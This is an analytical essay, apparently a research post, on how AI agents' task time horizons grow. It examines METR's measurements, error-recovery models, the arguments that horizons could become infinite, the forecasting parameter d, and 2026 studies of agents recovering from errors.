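The order fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't establish that any of these kinds of work has a threshold. Developers can use automatic checks as rewards in reinforcement learning, so models get the most practice where feedback is best, and agents may do better there partly because they make fewer errors in the first place. Greenblatt distinguishes a middle class of tasks, which developers can check during training but agents cannot check as they work. Agents seem to do much worse on these than on ES tasks, and only somewhat better than on tasks that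 are hard for anyone to check. If that impression is right, being able to check during the work matters more than having had checks in training. Nobody has yet measured the three classes side by side.

Separate thresholds for different kinds of task would make an average horizon hard to interpret. Suppose an agent always succeeds on some kinds of task, whatever their length, and these make up 45% of a test suite. On the rest, its success rate halves with each additional hour of task length. Its 50% horizon on the whole suite is about 3.5 hours. If the first group grows to 49% of the suite, the horizon rises to about 5.7 hours. At 50% or more, the horizon is infinite, although the agent still fails at almost all long tasks of the other kinds. A sudden jump in the reported horizon could therefore come from a modest increase in what agents can check, or from a change in the mix of tasks.

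Most large projects combine several kinds of work, and the kind with the worst feedback limits the agent's horizon. For example, an agent might get 1% of its steps wrong. On 95% of steps, tests let it repair 99.9% of its errors. On the other 5%, it relies on its own judgment and repairs 30%. In the free-repair model, its horizon is about 1,900 steps, compared with 69,000 if tests covered everything. Making the existing tests perfect would add only about 50 steps. In the database migration, an agent could test the conversion program exhaustively and still fail because it misjudged which customers the company wanted to keep.

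### Whether judgment carries over

The main objection to this view is that judging one's own work is a general skill. An agent that has learned from thousands of failed tests to doubt convenient results, look for independent evidence and make sure it can undo its actions could do the same when it runs a business or plans research. Training on easily checked tasks would then raise recovery rates on all kinds of tasks, and their thresholds would be similar.

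Agents' gains in running a business and designing evaluations give this reply some support, because that work is hard to check automatically. But those gains could also come from better general knowledge or from training on similar tasks. Greenblatt thinks that good judgment comes mostly from pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and that it doesn't currently carry over well between fields. Greenblatt estimates that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. Judgment would then still improve in fields without good automatic rewards, but it would lag behind.

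Other evidence suggests limited transfer. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Naam calculates that the gap between benchmark extrapolations and real work has been widening. In experiments by Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro repaired its errors far more reliably on logical formulas than on open-ended reasoning problems, where it had nothing to check its work against.

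Human experts also tend to develop reliable judgment when they soon find out whether they were right, as chess players and weather forecasters do. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists often get slow or ambiguous feedback, and tend not to develop reliable judgment even after long careers. Some habits carry over between fields, such as keeping records and asking for a second opinion, but they help mainly by providing better feedback.

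Agents could also build checks for work that lacks them, as they already do when they write test suites for software. They might simulate a slow market, or run a small experiment in place of an expensive one. An agent that could build good checks in any field would not need separate judgment for each. But a bad check misleads the agent that relies on it, and deciding whether a check is good usually requires judgment too. Models did poorly on METR's evaluation-design exercise, which tested a closely related skill.

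## The argument that the horizon becomes infinite

Agents now handle some kinds of long task far better than others. Some forecasters expect this difference to be temporary. They argue that AI will eventually match human experts at every task, and that its 50% horizon will then be infinite. The first of their two main arguments is based on how METR defines the length of a task, and does not involve error recovery. The second is about the skills that long tasks require, including correcting mistakes.

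### The argument from definition

Kwa and colleagues make the first argument in an appendix to their paper. Its steps are as follows.

1. The length of a task is the time human experts take to complete it.
2. Suppose developers build an AI that succeeds at least half the time on every task experts can complete.
3. There is then no length at which the AI's success rate falls below 50%, so its 50% horizon is infinite.
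4. An exponential curve has a finite value at every date.
5. If such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must therefore grow faster than exponentially at some point.

An infinite horizon in this sense "does not mean an arbitrarily capable AI", since the AI only has to do what experts can do. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that is almost perfectly reliable on tasks that take professionals ten years. If its horizon grew only by doubling, it would need four more doublings before it could handle 160-year tasks. Kokotajlo finds this hard to believe and expects such an AI to become able to handle tasks of any length without going through those doublings.

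The argument is valid, but it establishes little about the near future, because the horizon could grow at a steady exponential rate until just before the AI in step 2 arrives. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland called a sudden switch from exponential growth to infinity "kind of weird" and expected growth to speed up beforehand. His guess about how AI develops is plausible, but it does not follow from the definition.

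Critics object that step 2 assumes the conclusion. Someone who trusts the exponential trend can reverse the argument and infer that current methods will never produce the AI described in step 2. The argument also gives no reason to expect human-level AI sooner, since a forecaster who thought a ten-year horizon would be enough must now wait for an infinite one. Defenders reply that step 2 has independent support, because people are probably nowhere near the limits of coding ability and an AI could surpass them at every task length. This supports the claim that the horizon eventually becomes infinite, but doesn't establish when.

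Matching people is also not enough for step 2. METR's human participants completed only about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so an AI with the same success rate as them at every length would have a horizon of 1.5 hours. One alternative is to compare AI with people directly and look for the task length at which the AI stops doing better. On METR's data, this method gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The figure fell to 36 minutes under the assumption that better-motivated people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks. The AI and human success curves had almost the same slope, so a small change in either one greatly shifted the point where they crossed.

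### Human time and intrinsic difficulty

METR's horizons are human-relative because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. An intrinsic measure would use a property of the task itself, such as the number of steps or subtasks.

An infinite human-relative horizon is coherent. The horizon counts only tasks that humans can do, and an AI could in principle do all of them. Its horizon would then be infinite even if it failed at every task humans can't do.

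An infinite intrinsic horizon is much more doubtful. Tasks can have any number of steps and any difficulty, so there will always be some that a given AI cannot do. Any fixed risk of an unrecoverable error at each step also makes the horizon finite, as it does for systems that rely on redundancy.

An AI might reach an infinite horizon in human time through speed alone, without crossing a recovery threshold like the one in the progress-and-setback model. Suppose a coder works 100 times as fast as their colleagues and has a 2% chance of completing a task on each attempt. In the time a colleague takes to try once, the coder can make 100 attempts, with an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. This would work for tasks of any length, but only if the attempts are independent and the coder can tell when one has succeeded. A coder who has misunderstood the customer would probably make the same mistake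 on all 100 attempts.

### The argument from skills

The second argument, which Kokotajlo and Lifland both make, concerns what an AI has to learn.

1. If an AI can do tasks up to some length but no longer ones, it lacks a skill that the longer tasks require.
2. The longer tasks get, the fewer new skills each further doubling requires.
3. AI systems gain skills at a roughly steady rate as developers invest more.
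4. Each doubling of the horizon therefore takes less input than the one before, and once the AI has learned the last missing skill, its horizon has no limit.

In the AXRP interview, Lifland compares two fivefold increases in task length. Going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires learning many separate things. An agent that can complete 100-year tasks already has the general skills of long-horizon agency, which are planning, breaking down a task, judging progress and correcting mistakes, so it mostly needs to get slightly better at them to complete 500-year tasks.

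Error correction is central to this argument because an agent uses it so often. On a long project, the agent divides the work into subtasks and attempts them one at a time. If an attempt fails, it tries again or revises the plan. Better error correction therefore improves many steps of the same task and also helps with tasks in other fields, whereas knowledge of a particular database helps only when that database comes up.

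The free-repair model illustrates the difference. Suppose an agent's work draws equally on 100 specialties. The agent gets 1% of its steps wrong in each and repairs 90% of its errors, which gives it a horizon of 693 steps. If it stopped making errors in one specialty, its horizon would grow to 700 steps. If instead its recovery rate, r, rose from 90% to 95% in every specialty, its horizon would double.

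But a skill can be useful everywhere without making later doublings of the horizon easier. In this model, every doubling requires halving the share of unrepaired errors, so the skills argument works only if each halving is easier than the last. Li's error depth hypothesis suggests that each halving gets harder, since the errors that remain after each improvement would be the hardest to repair. The skills argument fits the progress-and-setback model better, because in that model a finite level of skill is enough for tasks of any length. The argument therefore depends on long tasks being mostly reversible and their errors being visible.

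Measurements so far give little support to the second premise. Fithian found that the difficulty of METR's tasks rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the time humans took, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it stayed nearly flat. This does not refute the premise, because Lifland expects the effect to become substantial only at horizons of weeks to months, and METR's suite had no tasks that long.

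The third premise is also open to doubt. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argues in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that doubling an AI's horizon should take about twice as much training compute, because the AI has to do twice as much work for each piece of feedback. Exponential growth in compute would then produce exponential growth in the horizon. Hilton also doubts that any skill lets people do projects of arbitrary length. A project of ten million person-years may be much harder than ten projects of a million each, because someone has to combine ten extremely intricate results. People also disagree about whether skills such as error correction develop all at once or gradually.

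### Chess and the limits of human ability

Hilton tests the skills argument on chess. The argument implies that once a chess program has mastered general skills such as tactics, raising its rating from 3400 to 3500 should be easier than raising it from 2400 to 2500. Progress in chess did not accelerate in this way.

Lifland replied to Hilton that a rating of 3400 is far above any human's (the best players are rated around 2800), whereas an AI that can do million-year tasks would only be about as good as the best people. In Lifland's comparison, going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks is like gaining 100 points, while going from million-year to ten-million-year tasks is like gaining a tiny fraction of a point.

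Both can be right, because they measure progress differently. A chess rating measures playing strength. The chess counterpart to METR's horizon would be the time a grandmaster needs per move to beat the best program. That time would have become infinite soon after 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, even though ratings showed no jump.

A simple model shows how the horizon becomes infinite. Suppose a player who thinks for T minutes per move has a rating of 2,800 − 300/T, so each extra minute helps less than the last. A program starts with a rating of 2,500 and gains 50 points every year.

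| Year | Program's rating | Minutes per move a person needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 1 |
| 1 | 2,550 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2,600 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2,650 | 2 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 3 |
| 5 | 2,750 | 6 |
| 6 | 2,800 | no amount is enough |

The first doubling takes three years, and the doubling from 3 minutes to 6 takes one. A year later the measure is infinite, although the program improved at a constant rate throughout and did not change in kind. The measure in the table becomes infinite because human players reach the limit of their ability, and a horizon measured in human time could become infinite for the same reason.

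### Tasks that few people finish

METR bases the length of a task only on successful attempts, which works well enough for short tasks but becomes misleading for very long ones. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which would make it a seven-year task. But many skilled mathematicians had tried and failed, and no employer could hire one and count on a proof in seven years.

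Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP, gave an extreme example. Suppose that one person in 10,000 can do a kind of task in an hour, and that an AI succeeds at 30% of such tasks. By METR's method, the AI's 50% horizon would be less than an hour, even though it does far better than people. METR acknowledges that measured task lengths would increase if it treated a failed attempt of several hours as evidence that the task takes longer.

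An AI with a finite horizon of ten years might therefore already outperform every human expert, so human-level AI may not require an infinite horizon. The omission also weakens the skills argument. If most people who try very long tasks fail at a growing share of them, the time humans take understates how much harder those tasks are, and later doublings may be harder than they look. Lifland prefers to define a task's length as the time a suitable person would take if they never gave up, even if they had to try every possible strategy. This definition is cleaner, but nobody can measure such times.

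A week-long benchmark task also differs from a week of real work, so an AI that can complete one may not be able to do a year's work one week at a time. Employers use week-long trials to choose people for jobs that last for years, but AI agents can already pass many such trials without being able to do the jobs.

METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take months involve other people. METR pointed out in January 2026 that a three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can work alone for three years. No task in the suite required the AI to interact with a person, so the results could not show which interpretation was right. An AI could also have an infinite horizon on one suite and a short one on another, since METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research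 tasks.

### The parameter d

Forecasters who accept either argument still have to decide how quickly growth speeds up. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) expresses this with a single number, d. Each doubling of the horizon requires d times as much input as the previous doubling. The model measures input in factors of ten of "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in efficiency.

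If d is 1, every doubling takes the same input, and the horizon grows exponentially as input increases. If d is above 1, doublings get harder. If d is below 1, growth is superexponential. When the first doubling takes an input of τ, the second takes dτ and the third d²τ, so infinitely many doublings take

τ + dτ + d²τ + … = τ / (1 − d)

This total is finite for any d below 1. It is 10 times the input for the first doubling if d is 0.9, the value in the project's original model, and 12.5 times if d is 0.92, the median in the newer one. The next table shows the input needed to go from a 12-hour horizon to longer ones, as a multiple of the input for the first doubling. A working year is 2,000 hours.

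| d | One working year | 125 working years | A million working years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 14.3 | 27.3 | never |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 13.4 | 24.0 | 100 |
| 0.92 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 11.2 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 10 |

Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and input keeps growing at the same pace. If d is 0.92, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. If d is 0.99, this takes 30 years, while an ordinary exponential trend would reach a horizon of a million years in about eight years. It therefore matters much more whether d is 0.92 or 0.99 than whether it is exactly 1 or slightly below.

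Oddly, the input the formula requires for an infinite horizon depends on τ and d but not on the current horizon, so an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would get there as soon as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. The modelers answer that τ should itself depend on the current horizon. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, an AI with a much shorter horizon would start with much harder doublings.

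### How far the forecasts move

With the default settings of the AI Futures Model, raising d from 0.92 to 1 delays superintelligence from July 2034 until after 2045. Superintelligence here means an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing d could move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This sensitivity was one reason to build the simpler model, which has 8 parameters instead of 33.

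Lifland set d mainly by intuition. According to the AXRP interview, Lifland first estimated how hard various increases in the horizon would be relative to each other, without checking what the estimates implied for the forecast. Lifland then chose a value of d that roughly matched these estimates, giving some weight to how well the curve fit past data. Superexponential growth had a weight of 45% in the original model, and Lifland now gives it 90%. Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could put the infinite horizon in 2045 and fit the past just as well. Lifland called the reliance on intuition "an unavoidable problem currently".

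The project has since reduced its dependence on d. Lifland and colleagues now give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. At that rate, the excess would take about 21 months to grow from 1 to the required 19. These inputs are uncertain too, but the forecast no longer requires an estimate of how much easier a 500-year task is than a 100-year one.

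### Whether the data show acceleration

Hilton thinks it unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a superexponential fit to METR's measurements. Hilton expects horizon growth to accelerate eventually, once AI speeds up its own development, but argues that present data give almost no information about when. In 2025, the case for acceleration rested on about a year of faster growth. Hilton attributed that growth to developers scaling up reinforcement learning from a low level of spending, which could not last. The few data points also came from similar models, so they were not independent.

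Hilton instead recommended an exponential forecast with wide error bars, using the past year's data to forecast one year ahead and the past five years' data for five years ahead. Lifland largely agreed about the data but replied that the case for superexponential growth was conceptual.

Later analysis supports Hilton on this point. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted several growth curves to METR's results and found that they matched the past equally well. The 50% horizon reaches 125 years around July 2032 with exponential growth, and around December 2029 with a superexponential curve. The analysis also included a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but the data hardly changed the initial guess about that date.

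The formula for d shows why past data reveal so little about whether the trend is exponential or superexponential. After three times the input needed for the first doubling, an exponential trend has multiplied the horizon by 8, and a trend with a d of 0.92 has multiplied it by 9.8. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one error in METR's statistical method lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is about as large as the difference between the two trends. Even after half the input needed for an infinite horizon, the superexponential trend would be only about four times as high as the exponential one.

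Mathematics may provide a better test. Hilton quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, on how long a mathematician would need for the problems that AI could solve in successive years. This time rose from about five seconds to one minute, ten minutes and then 100 minutes, or roughly tenfold a year. On that trend, Brown expected AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems perhaps in 2028, but it solved one of these seven famous problems, which each carried a million-dollar prize, in 2026.

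Hilton thinks this may be a case of superexponential growth and says that strong support for it would count against the argument from training compute. That argument assumes that the time a task takes people rises in step with the amount of work an AI has to do for each piece of feedback. In mathematics, the two may no longer rise together.

The evidence is still weak. A 50% horizon requires success on half of all problems of a given length, while announcements cover only the problems AI has solved, which may be unusually easy for it. Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability did not accelerate over the same period. Mathematics also has the best feedback of any field, so even a clear acceleration there would be weak evidence about d for work that is hard to check.

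## Whether recovery improves by degrees

In the skills argument, an agent eventually finishes learning to correct errors. Whether that happens depends on how the recovery rate, r, rises from one model generation to the next, and a gradual rise could lead to very different outcomes.

### Three gradual paths

An example agent in the free-repair model gets 1% of its steps wrong and initially repairs half of its errors. On the even path, the share it repairs, r, rises by ten percentage points each period. On the halving path, the share it leaves unrepaired halves each period. On the slow path, it leaves one error in two unrepaired at first, then one in four, one in six and so on.

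| Period | Even path: r | 50% horizon (steps) | Halving path: r | 50% horizon (steps) | Slow path: r | 50% horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 139 | 50% | 139 | 50% | 139 |
| 1 | 60% | 173 | 75% | 277 | 75% | 277 |
| 2 | 70% | 231 | 87.5% | 555 | 83% | 416 |
| 3 | 80% | 347 | 94% | 1,109 | 87.5% | 555 |
| 4 | 90% | 693 | 97% | 2,218 | 90% | 693 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite | 98% | 4,436 | 92% | 832 |

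None of the paths has a jump in r, but the horizon becomes infinite on the even path, doubles every period on the halving path, and grows by only 139 steps per period on the slow path.

On the even path, each doubling of the horizon takes half as long as the one before. Raising r from 50% to 75% takes two and a half periods, and raising it from 75% to 87.5% takes one and a quarter. If input grows steadily, the even path corresponds to a d of 0.5 in the AI Futures Model. The halving path corresponds to a d of 1, and the model's median d of 0.92 is much closer to that.

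METR's results are evidence against the even path, at least for METR's tasks as a whole. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. With a d of 0.5, all later doublings together would have taken only another 3.6 months, so the horizon would have become infinite before the end of the summer. But in November, the best models still had a horizon of about a working week.

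The end of the even path is also implausible, because the agent has to learn to repair the last tenth of its errors as quickly as each earlier tenth, and the last tenth probably contains the hardest ones, such as errors with no visible symptom. If 5% of errors are beyond repair, r stops at 95% and the horizon at about 1,400 steps. The halving path is more plausible, but it requires each halving to be as easy as the one before. If halvings get harder, the path looks more like the slow one.

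Models also make fewer errors over time. If the per-step error rate, ε, halves every period too, the horizon on the halving path quadruples each period instead of doubling. Even on the slow path, the horizon would then exceed 11,000 steps by period 4, mostly because of the falling error rate.

A lower error rate ε can also reduce the recovery rate r, as in the earlier example of slips and misunderstandings. If the weaker model in that example errs on 1% of steps and the stronger one on 0.3%, r falls from 28% to 16% even though the horizon nearly triples, from about 96 to 275 steps. Researchers therefore have to give different models the same errors to find out whether recovery itself is improving.

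### Missing skills and partial skills

In his version of the skills argument, Kokotajlo counts the skills that AI still lacks and assumes that probably none of them first becomes important on tasks longer than a few years. One reply is that AI rarely lacks a skill completely, and may improve at many skills gradually, from 50% of the human level to 60%, then 70%, and on to 200% or 300%. Kokotajlo agreed that many skills come in degrees but did not think this changed the analysis much.

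In the free-repair model, the conclusion depends on whether recovery improves by degrees. Suppose an agent makes ten equally common kinds of error. If it learns to repair one whole kind each period, r follows the even path and the horizon becomes infinite when the agent masters the tenth kind. If it instead improves at all ten kinds together and misses half as many errors each period, the horizon only doubles each period. In that case, the number of skills left to master doesn't indicate how fast the horizon will grow.

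But the reply also has a problem. If people already repair most of their errors, a recovery rate cannot reach 200% of the human level. For example, if people repair 90% of their errors, an agent that repairs all of its errors is at only 111% of the human rate. The percentages have to refer to some other scale, and the path r follows depends on which scale is used.

Kokotajlo's answer works better for tasks that resemble the progress-and-setback model, where an agent's skills only have to pass a threshold. In the earlier example, the horizon becomes infinite once the chance of progress per move passes about 52%, even though the agent still loses ground on almost half of its moves. An agent with partial skills can therefore have an infinite horizon if it can notice and undo its errors, but not if every missed error is fatal.

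### Jumps that come from the metric

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford University argued that many apparent jumps in language models' abilities came from how researchers scored the models. If a model gets credit for a long sum only when every digit is right, steady gains in accuracy per digit leave its score near zero for a long time and then raise it quickly. When Schaeffer's team scored each answer by how far it was from the right one, the jumps largely disappeared.

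Recovery can produce the same illusion. An agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong makes about 50 errors in a 5,000-step task. As r rises from 90% to 99%, its success rate jumps from 0.7% to 61%, which looks like a new ability, but the average number of unrepaired errors per task falls steadily from 5 to 0.5.

Defenders of all-or-nothing scores answer that these scores often measure what users need, and evidence from agents supports this. *When to Intervene?* examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% where they repaired some, and 20.6% where they repaired none. Partial recovery brought no visible benefit, though runs with several errors may have involved harder tasks.

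Some jumps in performance also remain when the metric changes. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance level until a model's training loss (its error in predicting text) fell below a certain value, even when the score gave partial credit. Neither study tested how agents recover from errors.

The metric argument accounts for the steep curves of the free-repair model, but not for the threshold in the progress-and-setback model. As tasks get longer, the success rate falls towards zero on one side of that threshold and levels off on the other, and changing the scale cannot remove this difference.

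### The same errors given to successive models

No published time series seems to track recovery from the same errors across several generations of models, although there is plenty of research on recovery. Chen and colleagues classed 245 of the 1,547 papers in their survey as work on self-correction and replanning.

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) come closest to testing whether recovery improves by degrees in *SecondChance*, which compares three OpenAI models. They collected errors that ten open-weight models had made while serving simulated customers or using software tools. In one, a model turned on roaming for the wrong phone line and got a message that the action had succeeded. They then restored the situation just after each error and let another model take over. In some runs, that model got no help. In others, it was told that an earlier action was wrong, which action it was, or how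 to repair it.

GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 date from March and April 2026, and GPT-6.1-sol is a later model. The table gives the share of runs in which each model corrected an error that had a known fix.

| Task and help given | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone customers, no help | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Phone customers, wrong action identified | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Phone customers, repair plan | 28% | 54% | 91% |
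| Software tools, no help | 0% | 11% | 25% |
| Software tools, repair plan | 35% | 68% | 74% |

The first two rows look like a jump, and the other three look like gradual improvement. Better detection cannot fully explain the jump, because GPT-5.5 hardly ever corrected an error even when the prompt identified the wrong action. Without help, GPT-5.5 completed the customer's task in two thirds of the phone runs and left the error in place every time. In the main study, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of runs without a repair plan, while no other model did so in more than 6%.

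This is weak evidence for a sudden change in recovery. GPT-5.4-mini is a smaller model and ran with its reasoning turned off. The 18 phone errors came from only 14 tasks, and 17 of the errors were of one kind, in which the agent had changed the wrong thing. One new habit, such as checking whose phone line an earlier action had affected, could explain much of the jump.

Even if r did jump from 0% to 50%, the jump would lengthen the horizon in the free-repair model no more than a later rise from 90% to 95% would.

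Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of their 129 errors (12%) could not be undone with the available tools. For nine software errors, they could identify exactly when repair became impossible, and in all nine it was when the error was made. If 12% of all errors could not be undone, r could not exceed 88%, and better recovery could lengthen the horizon at most about 8.6 times. The real share may differ, because they chose the errors to cover a range of types rather than to represent ordinary work. Twelve of the 57 errors with a known fix were never corrected by any model.

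### Stronger and larger models

Most other studies compare models of different strength at about the same date. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), Hu, Li and colleagues gave six models 184 long computer tasks and identified the decisive error in each of 619 failed runs. They then restarted each model from points in its own failed runs, 0 to 25 steps after the decisive error, without telling it that anything had gone wrong.

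| Model | Tasks completed from a clean start | Errors noticed | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 38% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69% | 33% | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 67% | 31% | 12% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18% | 28% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9% | 20% | 0.4% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5% | 20% | 0.4% |

Stronger models recovered more often, but their recovery rates lagged far behind their general ability. In the free-repair model, an r of 22% lengthens the horizon by only 28%, so most of GPT-5.5's advantage would have to come from making fewer errors. However, these figures understate r because every error came from a run that had already failed, which excluded errors that a model had repaired the first time. The strongest models probably also faced the hardest errors.

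Recovery did change abruptly with delay. The software showed each model only its 20 most recent screenshots. Twenty steps after an error, Claude Opus 4.8 still recovered 18% of the time. At 25 steps, when the error had dropped out of view, none of the six models recovered. That result comes from only 180 runs, most of them by weak models. Still, if missing screenshots caused the drop, showing models more screenshots could raise recovery suddenly without any improvement in their skills.

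*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 400 tasks in which tools returned either an error message or a plausible but wrong result. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in success on tasks without faults, but only 4.9 points in recovery from faults. At that rate, raising recovery by 50 points would take about ten tenfold increases. The trend is based on few models from several developers, and it compares models by size rather than release date.

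Recovery depended more on how visible the fault was than on its size. With a prompt that warned about tool failures, models recovered from 81% of temporary error messages but only about 28% of temporary wrong results. The warning itself raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on tasks with a temporary wrong result from 7% to 43%, so a few sentences in a prompt can help as much as a new generation of models.

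Other 2026 tests also found that agents recover less than half the time. In *UndoBench* (2026), agents completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong, and recovered from an injected fault on the same tasks 46.7% of the time. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) traced 1,122 runs from their first mistake and found that the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of them. If r is between 30% and 47%, recovery lengthens the horizon by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.9. Most of the growth in horizons since 2019 would then have come from other causes, unless agents recover far more often on METR's tasks.

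METR's comparison of failed runs covers a longer period, from a November 2023 GPT-4 model to o1, which came out a year later. o1 repeated failed actions less often, which is a sign of better recovery, but two models are too few to show whether the improvement was gradual. Kwa and colleagues noted that agents still struggled where feedback was unclear, though success on such "messier" tasks rose about as fast as success on cleaner ones.

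### Training agents to recover

Developers can also train for recovery. Hu and colleagues built 8,577 examples in which an agent inherits an error and repairs it, and trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on them. The model's recovery rate on its own earlier failures rose from 0.35% to 10.33%. Training on a similar amount of error-free work left the rate at 0.35%. Recovery can therefore stay flat while a model gets better at tasks, then rise when developers train for it.

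The recovery training also raised the model's success rate on clean starts from 9% to 24.5%. The measured gain in recovery is too small to explain this increase, because in the free-repair model, repairing another 10% of errors would have raised success only to about 12%. The trained model probably also learned to make fewer errors, or to repair more errors of the kind missing from the sample of failures.

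*PivotOPD* (2026) gives some evidence on whether recovery improves evenly or one kind of error at a time. Qwen3-8B, a small model, replayed the same 72 serious mistakes eight times each, before and after training. After standard training guided by a stronger model, recovery improved on 20 of the mistakes, worsened on 4 and stayed the same on 48. A method aimed at the serious mistakes improved recovery on most of them.

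*When to Intervene?* found a similar pattern within a run. Agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors when an earlier error had been of the same type, but from 47.5% when it had been of a different type. The gap may exist only because some types are easier to repair. Both results fit Kokotajlo's picture of separate skills better than the idea that everything improves together. They do not show that the list of skills is short, or that the last ones are as easy to learn as the first.

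### Signs in the success curves

Success rates on tasks of different lengths offer indirect evidence. Newer models had a lower hazard overall, but k, which measures how the hazard changes with length, did not fall. This is little evidence about r, because in the free-repair model k is 1 whatever the value of r. Recovery could therefore have followed any of the three paths. A flat k is evidence only against a shift towards the progress-and-setback model, and that evidence is weak because k also depends on the mix of tasks.

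Lifland made a more specific prediction in the AXRP interview, released in August 2026. As agents get better at planning and correcting mistakes, their success rates should fall less steeply with task length. Eventually, AI should outperform people by more on long tasks than on short ones. Lifland thought this flattening was "maybe not happening yet". METR's longest measured horizon at the time of the recording was about 14 hours.

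In METR's formula, a flatter curve has a lower steepness, β. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, lowering β from 0.9 to 0.5 raises success on 120-hour tasks from 11% to 24%. But like a lower k, it also reduces success on short tasks, from 89% to 76% on 72-minute tasks. The formula is therefore poorly suited to detecting the change Lifland expects, unless the horizon grows enough to offset this loss.

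A simpler test is to compare how fast the 50% and 80% horizons grow. If the curve were flattening, the 50% horizon would grow faster, because it is 4.7 times as long as the 80% horizon at a β of 0.9 and 16 times as long at a β of 0.5. In METR's 2025 data, the two horizons doubled at almost exactly the same pace, and in its March 2026 comparison, a curve with the same slope for every model gave the best predictions.

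These results do not refute Lifland, because METR's suites have had few tasks long enough for the expected effect to be large. A flatter curve would not prove the theory either, because the curve could also flatten if agents mastered easily checked projects of any length and kept failing at the rest. Flattening would be good evidence of better recovery only if it appeared within one kind of work while success on short tasks held steady.
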